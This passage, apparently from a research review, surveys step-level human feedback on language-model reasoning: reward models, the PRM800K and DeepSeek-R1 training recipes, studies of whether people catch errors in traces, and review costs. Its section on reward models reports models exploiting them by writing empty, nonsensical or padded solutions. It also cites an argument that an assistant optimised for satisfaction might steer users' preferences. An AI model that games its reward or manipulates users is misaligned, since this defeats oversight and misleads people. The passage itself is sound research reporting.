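Two people rated each trace. The lower figure in brackets counts traces in which both raters found an error, and the higher figure counts those in which at least one did. The raters disagreed so often that the size of the difference is very uncertain, but the model trained on human-written solutions had fewer faulty traces in both comparisons. Its final answers were only slightly better.

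Only the last row uses people's judgements of the model's steps. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers counted every step before the marked one as correct, and the marked step and every later one as incorrect. They dropped about a fifth of the data, because some annotators agreed too rarely with others and some problems were ambiguous. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

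These labels added very little. Using a reward model trained on them, instead of one trained on answers alone, lowered wrong answers from 14.8% to 14.1% and faulty traces from 4.4% to 3.5%. When the researchers also used the reward models to train the answering model further, the version with step labels did no better, with 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% faulty traces, against 12.7% and 3.4% for the version without them. The study is therefore better evidence for human-written solutions than for human judgements of steps.

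The reward model trained on answers apparently also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

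A reward model can also help a system decide when not to answer. When a system used the reward model trained on step labels to decline the 30% of problems whose chosen solutions scored lowest, its error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### How OpenAI collected 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

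The study's main text describes "neutral" as a label for ambiguous steps, but the labelling instructions defined it more exactly. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress toward the solution. All other steps were negative. In the egg problem, "she has 16 eggs" would be neutral and "16 − 3 = 13" would be positive. Since the labellers worked from the instructions, many neutral labels in the dataset probably mark correct steps that made no progress, rather than doubtful ones.

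Labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them toward one way of solving the problem. Knowing the answer could help them notice their own misunderstandings. It also put them in a better position to judge the steps than a user who doesn't know the answer.

About the first 5% of the labels came from a more interactive procedure. At each step, the labeller rated several possible next steps. If all were negative, the labeller could write a better one. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positive ones. This procedure was close to stepwise confirmation and similarly tiresome. The alternatives were often repetitive. Some solutions had long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress, while others needed constant correction.

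For the rest of the dataset, labellers read the model's finished solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Before starting, each labeller had to judge 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of work. They removed labellers whose work slipped too far in quality and used common mistakes to prepare training material. The public release also includes the quality-control labels and unfinished tasks, which bring the total to 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions.

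Only 14% of the solutions in the training data reached the right answer, yet 73% of the labelled steps were correct. A failed solution usually starts well, so labelling its steps gives many examples of good reasoning and one of bad reasoning.

### From step labels to one score

The process reward model reads a solution and, at the end of each step, predicts the label a person would give. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the predictions:

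score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that step i is correct, with neutral steps counted as correct. A solution with step probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 scores

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.40 ≈ 0.38

A rival solution with 0.90 at every step scores 0.73 overall. It wins even though its first two steps score lower, because one doubtful step is enough to make a solution lose.

Multiplication also slightly penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, about the same as two steps at 0.90 each. The alternative is to score a solution by its weakest step, but the choice made little difference, with accuracy ranging only from 77.4% to 78.2% across four versions of the formula.

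The main test used 500 problems that the researchers kept out of the training data. The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and three methods each chose an answer. One method, an outcome reward model, predicts only whether the final answer is right. The researchers also used recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

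| Method | MATH, 500 problems | Recent exams, 234 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Majority vote | 69.6 | 61.3 |

On the MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues found that the process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions it could choose from. On the exams, the process reward model beat majority vote in all four groups of questions. The outcome reward model did worse than majority vote in calculus, chemistry and physics, and beat it overall only because of the competition questions.

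All the methods chose from the same solutions, so none of these gains came from changing the model that wrote the solutions. For one problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded. The process reward model still picked a correct solution, which a majority vote would have been very unlikely to do.

The process reward model also made mistakes that a person might make. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. The model solving it counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and the process reward model accepted this count. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she chose, so there are ten favourable outcomes and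 the answer is 1/3.

### Was it the step labels that helped?

The comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model had more than ten times as many, while the researchers had deliberately filled the process reward model's set with difficult cases.

Collecting enough human labels for a fair comparison would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of the labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the feedback. This was either the large model's label for each step, its label for the whole solution, or a program's check of the final answer.

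Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The large model's verdicts on whole solutions came next, noticeably ahead of the answer check. The researchers attribute this gap to the answer check marking solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The remaining advantage of step labels must come from showing where the error is. On hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so marking another one as wrong teaches a reward model little.

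The DeepMind study may have found so little benefit from step labels because it had relatively few of them. In this experiment's small-scale results, a few step labels worked about as well as many answer labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared only as their number grew. DeepMind had fewer than 10,000 step labels, while its outcome reward model learned from 96 solutions per problem. The two studies also used different problems and models, so scale may not fully explain the difference.

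### Choosing which solutions to label

A person's label is most useful where the reward model is wrong. If the model already gives 16 × 2 = 32 a low probability, another negative label on that step changes very little. Lightman and colleagues therefore showed labellers mostly convincing wrong answers, which are solutions that scored highly but ended in the wrong result. If the 29-dollar trace scores 0.9 and the answer key has 26, the reward model must be mistaken about at least one step. They collected the human labels in ten rounds and retrained the reward model after each one to find new examples of its mistakes.

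To measure the benefit, they went back to small models:

1. They trained a small reward model on one solution per problem.
2. This model scored 1,000 further solutions to each problem.
3. The researchers selected a batch in which 80% were the most convincing wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the remaining solutions, right or wrong.
4. The large process reward model labelled the batch, and they trained a new small reward model on the labels.

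This selection was an estimated 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random, so about 100,000 labels chosen this way would be as useful as 260,000 random ones.

The saving might be smaller with human labellers. A large model labelled every solution in this test, whereas people make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed. People may also miss more errors in convincing wrong answers, which are selected because their errors look right. The model trained on the largest selected dataset did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because that dataset used a fifth of the available solutions and so had less variety.

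The test also left out the repeated retraining of the selecting model that was used to collect PRM800K. When the researchers tried this retraining at small scale, the process became unstable, the results were no better, and they couldn't find out why. The 2.6-fold saving therefore comes from selection without repeated retraining.

Selecting wrong answers also requires an answer key. When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can still look for solutions the reward model is unsure about, but can't tell which of its confident judgements are wrong.

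### Corrections and explanations

A step label marks an error but doesn't provide a correction. Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) tested whether more detailed feedback helps in *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*. In this Amazon study, ten annotators spent about a month on the traces. The paper reports 2,200 traces, but its figures for the two sets of questions add up to 2,361.

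The annotators first broke each question into smaller ones, which improved their later work. They then edited the trace until it was correct, chose one or more error types, and explained what was wrong and in which step. One question was whether the actor who voiced the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* is still alive. The model answered yes, saying that Robin Williams voiced the character and is still alive. The annotator corrected the trace to say that Williams died in 2014 and recorded a factual error in step 2. The most common problem was a missing fact, which affected about half of the traces.

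The researchers used the feedback on two older models' traces to train Llama 2, then tested it on about 200 new questions from each set. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Method | StrategyQA | Sports questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training, four worked examples in the prompt | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| Training on corrections, error types and explanations as separate tasks | 60.8 | 74.7 |
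| The same training, with a vote that gives less weight to answers the model judges faulty | 57.9 | 68.2 |
| Training to name the error in a faulty trace and rewrite it | 55.5 | 75.8 |

On the sports questions, the best two methods gained 15 and 16 points. On StrategyQA, the best gain was less than half a point, or about one question, and the other methods lowered accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that the sports questions all ask whether a sentence is plausible, such as one in which an ice hockey player performs a football trick. A few hundred corrections could teach a model how to approach such questions, while each StrategyQA question needs different facts.

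The sports result doesn't show how much of the gain came from human feedback. The baseline wasn't trained on these questions, and a model trained only on the right answers might have improved too.

The corrections seem to have been the useful part of the feedback. When Joshi and colleagues left out the error types, accuracy on the sports questions rose from 75.5% to 76.5%. When they left out the explanations instead, it rose to 79.5%. Neither change made much difference on StrategyQA. For improving answers, asking annotators to classify and explain each error was probably not worth the extra work.

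The error types did have another use, teaching the model to judge traces. Before training, Llama 2 recognised only 9.7% of the flawed StrategyQA traces and accepted 92% of the sound ones. After training, it flagged every flawed trace but accepted only 29.3% of the sound ones, so a user would have to put up with many false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 89.5%, only slightly better than the 85.7% that a program would score by always answering "flawed". The test included only about 24 sound traces, so the acceptance rate for those is very rough.

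### When a program can check the answers

By 2025, developers had a way to train reasoning models without anyone judging steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A model called R1-Zero wrote 16 traces for each question, and a program compared the final answers with the correct one or ran the code against tests. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, a right answer earned r = 1 and a wrong one r = 0. The system then compared each trace with the others in its group:

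A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens of a trace more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 traces for the egg problem end in the right answer, 26, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A is then about +1.7 for each of those 4 traces and about −0.6 for each of the others.

Every step in a trace gets the same value. The trace with 16 − 3 = 12 and 12 × 2 = 26 gets +1.7 although both steps are wrong, and a trace with one mistake after a good start gets −0.6 on every step. This works because bad steps lead to wrong answers more often than good ones do, and the difference adds up over very many attempts.

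The results were strong enough to change how developers train reasoning models. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, without any human-written traces. It scored 95.9% on the 500 problems that OpenAI had used to test its process reward model, where using that model to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem had reached 78.2%. Very different models wrote the solutions, so these scores aren't a fair comparison of training methods, but they show how much developers could achieve without step labels.

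DeepSeek also tried process reward models but gave them up for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since machine labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the reward model, which then needs retraining. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, the use OpenAI had tested.

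*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives an example of the third problem. When a small model was trained against a reward model that had learned from PRM800K's human labels, it began to write empty or nonsensical responses, which scored highly. Multiplying step scores would encourage such responses, because each additional step can only lower the product. When the researchers replaced the human labels with labels from a model that had learned without human supervision, the trivial responses disappeared, but the small model still exploited the reward by writing the whole solution as one long step.

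*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the opposite behaviour, in which a model pads its solution with wordy, empty steps. According to the survey, rewards based on checked answers are much harder to exploit. A reward model that can pick the best of 1,860 solutions is therefore not necessarily safe to train against, because training pushes the model towards solutions that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

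### Human-revised traces as starting data

R1-Zero was hard to read and often switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a trace. To produce a model people would like to use, DeepSeek started again from the same base model, but first trained it on thousands of more readable traces. People helped to make them:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of questions, and programs kept those with a right answer and a readable format.
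2. Annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style.
3. A language model used these as examples to rewrite many more.
4. People checked all the results.

In this procedure, people mainly influenced the style of the reasoning, most of which came from the model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this was done mainly to improve the product, since users find a reasoning trace more engaging when it reads like a person's first-person thoughts. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

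The table shows how the models scored on three mathematics tests and on a test of following instructions, in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | CNMO 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| New model after the starting traces | 59.0 | 94.2 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| After further training on checked answers | 74.0 | 95.9 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

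Training on the starting traces alone produced a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at competition mathematics. DeepSeek attributes this weakness to the small number of traces. Most of the loss on AIME disappeared once the company trained the model on checked answers, but on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, even the final model stayed 9 points behind R1-Zero. The revised traces clearly helped with readability and following instructions, but there is no sign here that they improved the model's reasoning.

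DeepSeek suspects that human-written solutions can limit a model, because people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. This is consistent with the DeepMind study, where imitating such solutions mainly reduced faulty steps and barely improved the answers. The DeepMind model was also much weaker, so it had more to learn from people.

Other companies adopted a similar recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo as examples. It also says that many developers now start with traces from existing models, which they filter and polish. A person's careful revision of a trace can therefore influence later models, even if the developers of those models never hire an annotator.

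### Where people still judge steps

Automatic answer checks only work where a program can recognise a right answer, so DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions. For tasks without a reliable signal, it had people help create example responses and kept the reinforcement learning short. Uesato and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2022, recommending outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere.

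They also gave a safety argument for judging steps. In mathematics, bad reasoning usually harms the result, but in other work, bad behaviour can improve it. An assistant trained to maximise users' satisfaction over time might learn to steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action when it happened, the assistant would gain nothing from changing their later ratings. The argument assumes that people can recognise manipulative actions.

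*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that feedback on steps is often the main training signal in fields such as medicine, finance and science. Its reasons are that a correct diagnosis based on flawed reasoning can still lead to harm, and that the outcome of a treatment or an investment may not be known for years.

However, that feedback increasingly comes from machines. *FaithMed* (2026) trains medical models with a judge, presumably another model, that scores each step against a written rubric. The judge assesses how the model frames the question at the start, how it looks for evidence when it searches, and how it appraises and applies the evidence afterward. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for reward models in medicine, describes human step labels as costly and difficult to scale. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*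 (2026) treats getting reliable step labels without human labeling as the field's central challenge.

In 2026, the human step labels with the clearest role are old ones such as PRM800K, which researchers still use to train baseline reward models for comparison with new methods. It is harder to tell how many new labels companies are buying, because they publish little about their data. When outside researchers examined R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), they knew that annotators had corrected some of its starting traces, but not exactly what the data contained. New step labels may well be common in specialist fields without appearing in any paper.

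## Can people find the errors in a long trace?

People can usually find the errors in a short trace if they know to look for them, but there is little evidence that they can in a long one. In two controlled studies, readers of traces with about four to seven steps found between half and nearly all of the planted errors, depending on the format. Studies of longer traces have mostly measured whether people accept the final answer or how highly they rate a tool.

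Finding an error can involve three tasks. A reviewer of the 29-dollar trace might have to judge whether the answer is right, locate the first wrong step (16 × 2 = 32), or correct it (16 − 3 = 13). Someone who can do one can't necessarily do the others. For example, a person who notices that two steps contradict each other may not know which one to change.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 crowd workers each read one trace and say whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers didn't ask them to locate or fix any error. Each trace led to a moral verdict on a social situation, which the workers saw as an image with a short description.

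GPT-4V wrote the traces, and another model and two people checked that they were sound. The researchers left some of them clean and gave each of the others one flaw:

- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they reversed the main claim of such a sentence, so that it clashed with the rest of the trace.
- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

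They also varied the verdict, so that half of the traces ended in the one the source dataset lists as correct and half in the opposite one. The table shows the percentage of readers who reported an error.

| Trace | All readers | Verdict matches the dataset | Verdict is the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 4 | 27 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 55 | 82 |
| Hallucination | 66.3 | 51 | 78 |

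Omissions were by far the hardest flaw to notice. To notice one, a reader has to work out what the text should have included, whereas contradictions and invented details appear in the text itself. For example, "She has 16 eggs, so she earns 16 × 2 = 32 dollars" looks correct to anyone who has forgotten the 3 eggs she eats. Some readers may also have filled in the missing premise themselves or thought it too obvious to state, and it is debatable whether they missed an error at all.

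Readers reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was the opposite of the dataset's, but they also reported errors in 27% of the clean traces with such a verdict. The gap in error reports between contradictory and clean traces was about the same either way, at 51 and 55 percentage points. Disagreeing with the answer seems to have made people more likely to report an error, but not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

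Reviewers may be more likely to miss errors when they already like the answer. Among readers of flawed traces, those who missed the flaw rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.21 for clean traces. Those who reported an error averaged 3.30. This difference alone doesn't show whether agreement discourages checking or finding a flaw reduces agreement. The comparison between the two verdicts is better evidence that the answer affects how people check, because the researchers controlled which verdict people saw.

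A confident tone also made people less likely to report an error. The researchers added hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", or confident phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", without changing the reasoning. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed, so the confident wording apparently reduced scrutiny without making the verdict more convincing. These averages seem to include the clean traces, since the flawed ones alone would average about 58%. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, although the effect was strongest for omissions.

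Simply showing the reasoning can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that an AI lacked a crucial piece of information. They still agreed with it more often when they saw its reasoning (about 81.5% of the time) than when they didn't (77.3%). Brief and extensive reasoning raised agreement equally.

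### Locating the wrong step

In a yes/no test, a reader who reports an error may not mean the planted one. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by also asking readers to identify the faulty step. (This is a different group from those behind Deep Interaction and *When Should Users Check?*) In the study, 125 undergraduates each reviewed ten solutions to grade-school word problems, each four to seven steps long. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error.

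Each student used one of four displays. The control group saw plain text. Another group saw the same text one step at a time, with a summary of the problem beside it and a consistent colour for each quantity. The other two displays kept the summary and colours, but one showed the steps as lines of simple code and the other showed them as a graph, where arrows connected each quantity to the results that depended on it.

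| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong steps located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, but did not differ significantly from each other. No two displays differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same test statistic for judging, locating and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three, so the overall significance tests need checking.

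The judging scores are less informative than they seem because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every one as incorrect would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The locating scores are more informative because a student can't find an error just by assuming there is one. Even so, these students probably read more carefully than someone whose model is nearly always right, because they met one wrong solution after another.

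More structure in a trace doesn't always help people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, with about four steps per trace. They planted a wrong calculation or a wrong premise in some traces and asked 50 participants to locate any error. The table shows, in percentages, how often participants found the planted error, how often they reported one in a sound trace, and how many liked each format best.

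| Format | Errors located | False alarms | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step text | 95.5 | 7.7 | 22 |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5 | 20.8 | 22 |
| Majority-vote trace with its level of agreement | 73.2 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Answer without step-by-step prompting | 60.0 | 12.5 | 6 |
| Plan, then its execution | 57.1 | 19.2 | 26 |
| General template, then its application | 52.2 | 17.4 | 14 |

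The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for locating errors. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but they raised the most false alarms with it. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which format will help them check a trace.

These percentages are based on small numbers of responses. A rate of 95.5% would come from 21 correct responses out of 22, and the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could differ by just three responses. The gap between ordinary text and the plan format in errors located is harder to attribute to chance.

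These results don't necessarily contradict the benefit of graphs. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues changed how the same reasoning looked, while Lim and colleagues had the model write a new solution for each format. Showing existing connections may help readers, but adding plans and templates gives them more text to check. The planted errors also differed. The undergraduates who located only 66.1% of errors in plain text faced nine types, including missing steps. The display may hardly matter when the task is easy. In *ReTrace* (2025), readers judged 17 of 18 answers correctly from the raw trace, 16 with one visual display and 17 with another.

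False alarms probably add up over a longer trace. If the rate for ordinary text, 7.7% per four-step trace, applied independently to every four steps, a reader would raise at least one false alarm in about a third of sound 20-step traces. With the series of smaller problems, the figure would be more than two-thirds.

### When the trace runs to a hundred steps

Traces from current reasoning models can be far longer than those in these experiments, and they often return to earlier steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to understand a faulty trace, identify its wrong steps and explain the causes, then surveyed them online. Several found the trace too long and repetitive, and wanted a summary. Four couldn't connect premises to conclusions, because the model had corrected itself, branched off or jumped abruptly to a new point. To check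 a claim, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

The users also read in different ways. One first considered whether the plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and another searched the repetitive passages for signs that the model was having trouble. Each strategy can save time, but readers could miss an error in a part of the trace they skip.

Chen and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag to help people find errors in a trace. It splits the trace into sentences, sets aside those with nothing to check, and works out which of the remaining steps depend on which. It checks factual claims against web sources. For logical steps, it translates the premises and conclusion into formulas and uses a program called a solver to test whether the conclusion follows. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs from each one to the later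 steps that rely on it.

In one session, a mathematics student examined a 97-step calculation. She clicked on the final answer, which the tool had marked as affected by an earlier error, and followed the red path back to that error. The model had needed to borrow one from the thousands digit in a subtraction but had not reduced that digit.

The tool's judgements still need a lot of checking. On 13 long traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, it found about 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked. Only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong, or roughly two false alarms for every real error. Many of the false alarms came in bursts, because one mistaken flag on an early step can lead the tool to flag the steps that depend on it.

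Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the solution was correct. But Chen and colleagues didn't report how many errors the participants found, and nobody used plain text for comparison, so the study can't support the paper's claim that the tool works better than reading the text alone. Participants could often see why a factual claim was wrong as soon as they read the evidence, but logical errors took more thought. One said finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

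In a long trace, it also matters which error a person finds. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that 79.6% of the errors in reasoning models' traces have no connection to the final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of thought. Another 6% or so connect to an answer that is still right. The remaining errors, about one in seven, contribute to a wrong answer. A reviewer who starts at the top and stops at the first mistake could easily spend time on one that the model later abandoned. The advice to fix the earliest error, which Li and colleagues' experiments support, should probably apply only to errors that the answer depends on.

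### Do experts do better?

People who know the subject do better, at least at judging the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw DeepSeek-R1's raw trace or some other explanation. Each group had 25 people.

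Participants who saw only the answer judged correctly 80.0% of the time on problems they said they could answer immediately, and 46.7% of the time, no better than chance, on problems they said they couldn't solve. With the trace, these figures were 63.6% and 58.9%. The trace may have helped people on problems they couldn't solve, but it didn't help on problems they could answer immediately. There were few of the latter, so the drop from 80.0% to 63.6% is weak evidence that the trace did harm.

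The trace raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4%, but only because people accepted more of the right answers, 75.0% compared with 60.4%. They accepted 54% of the wrong answers with or without it. Palod and colleagues write that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, but in their data acceptance rose only for correct answers. The full trace didn't help lay readers catch errors, much as seeing the reasoning didn't help the undergraduates in Zhu and colleagues' study. An explanation with arguments both for and against the answer lowered the share of wrong answers accepted to 46.9%.

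No study here gave the same traces to lay readers and experts, and the studies of trained people usually report how often those people agree, not how often they are right. In Pham, Le and Luu's *GRACE* (2026), four trained annotators worked in pairs on 2,044 steps. Both members of a pair labelled each step as supported or unsupported by the source documents, and gave the type of error if it was unsupported. A fifth person settled disagreements. The project calls a supported step "faithful", which here doesn't mean that the step reflects how the model reached its answer.

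The annotators' agreement, measured by a statistic called Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the type of error. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of steps on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If each marks 40% of steps as unsupported, they would agree by chance on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of steps, and a kappa of 0.82 means that they agree on about 91%. If each marked only 5%, chance agreement would already be 90.5%, and agreeing on 91% would give a kappa of about 0.05. Raw agreement can therefore be high even when two annotators almost never mark the same errors.

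A high kappa shows that annotators apply labels consistently, but they can agree and still be wrong, for example when they both overlook the same omission. The *GRACE* annotators had the same training and the same list of error types, and they could see the correct answer. The result is still encouraging, because Pham and colleagues deliberately chose traces on which three language models had disagreed. But the traces were short, typically four or five steps, and the annotators had to consider every step, which is quite different from skimming a hundred steps as a user might.

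Checking each step found problems that checking only the final answer would have missed. Of the *GRACE* traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer.

Agreement is lower when experts have to decide how serious an error is. In Ospanov, Feng and colleagues' *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. The solutions contained deliberate errors matched to deductions in the marking scheme. The experts' grades were identical 58% of the time, within one point 85% of the time, and within two points 94% of the time.

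Their kappa was nevertheless 0.76, because the researchers used a weighted version that gives small disagreements little weight. A disagreement between grades i and j is weighted by (i − j)²/49, so grades of 6 and 7 count as only 1/49 of the disagreement between 0 and 7. This makes sense for a competition, where one point rarely matters much. But it doesn't measure whether graders found the same errors, which matters most to someone who wants to correct a proof. Two experts could both give a proof 5 points while objecting to different lines, and this would count as perfect agreement.

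### Supplying the repair

None of these studies measured whether people could write a correct replacement for a wrong step. The *GRACE* annotators explained what was wrong with each unsupported step but didn't rewrite it. Some ReasonDiag users complained that the tool marked errors without helping to fix them.

The best evidence on repair comes from the students who tested Deep Interaction. They repaired most of the solutions, but they knew from the start that every solution was wrong. The people who corrected GPT-3's steps for Cai and colleagues may have been able to see the correct answers.

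Repair isn't always the hardest of the three tasks. Someone who can solve the egg problem can write 16 − 3 = 13 without working out why the model multiplied 16 by 2, and might find it quicker to replace the whole trace than to read it. But someone who depends on the model may easily locate a contradiction and be unable to repair it, because they can't tell which of the two statements is true. Locating and repairing an omission are almost the same task, because a reader who notices a missing step has usually worked out what it should be.

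## What does human review cost, and how does the cost grow?

In the best-documented case, experts took about two and a half hours to review one hard mathematical proof, which would cost about $130 to $185 at the rates advertised to mathematicians. Correcting a model's reasoning on a short word problem can take half a minute. The cost grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning trace, and faster if the model writes a whole new solution after every correction.

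A rough formula is

cost = steps × minutes per step × reviewers × rounds × hourly wage ÷ 60

Suppose two people each check the 29-dollar trace twice, once before a correction and once after, and spend half a minute on each of its two steps. Their combined time is 2 people × 2 checks × 2 steps × 0.5 minutes = 4 minutes, which costs $4 at a wage of $60 an hour.

### Why length and corrections multiply

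A longer trace has more steps to read and usually more errors. Suppose one step in 50 is wrong, the reviewer reports one error after each full reading, and the model then writes a new solution that fixes that error without adding others. A trace of n steps needs n/50 readings to find all the errors and a final reading to confirm that none remain, so the reviewer reads n × (1 + n/50) steps in total.

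The last column of the table shows what happens if the reviewer stops at each error and the model continues from there, keeping the steps already approved. The reviewer then reads each step once, plus a replacement for each wrong one.

| Steps in the trace | Wrong steps | Steps read if the model starts over | Steps read if approved steps stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 51 |
| 100 | 2 | 300 | 102 |
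| 200 | 4 | 1,000 | 204 |

Going from 100 to 200 steps more than triples the review work if the model starts over after each correction, but only doubles it if the model keeps the approved steps. A reviewer could also report every error at once, which would take only two readings. This works less well when later steps depend on earlier mistakes, because the model has to rewrite those later steps anyway.

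Length and difficulty also affect the other parts of the formula. In a long trace, a reviewer may have to search further back for a step's premise, which adds minutes. A harder problem takes longer to review per step and needs a higher-paid reviewer.

### How long experts take

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for the labour. The researchers had people grade proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to provide labels for testing machine checkers. The 80 problems came from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. After the researchers removed unsuitable responses, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained.

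Grading 200 solutions once and reviewing them three times took more than 500 hours, or about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. On average, grading a solution took 90 minutes and reviewing it took 63. These averages add up to 510 hours for 200 solutions, so the 63 minutes presumably cover all three reviews, at about 21 minutes each. Later rounds therefore take much less time than the first, and multiplying the first round's time by four would overstate the total.

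Some solutions took up to four hours to review, even though 35 of the 52 annotators had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators also had the official solutions and could use mathematical software and language models.

This is partly because the instructions required annotators to confirm, whenever a proof used a theorem, that the theorem's assumptions held and that the model had applied it properly. If a proof said that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to check that it did. In one solution, Gemini stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, a gap that is easy to miss when the surrounding algebra is correct.

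The annotators labelled every step and marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier error. Lightman and colleagues had their labellers stop at the first error. Errors in the olympiad proofs tended to appear after only a few steps, so stopping at the first one would probably have saved a good deal of time.

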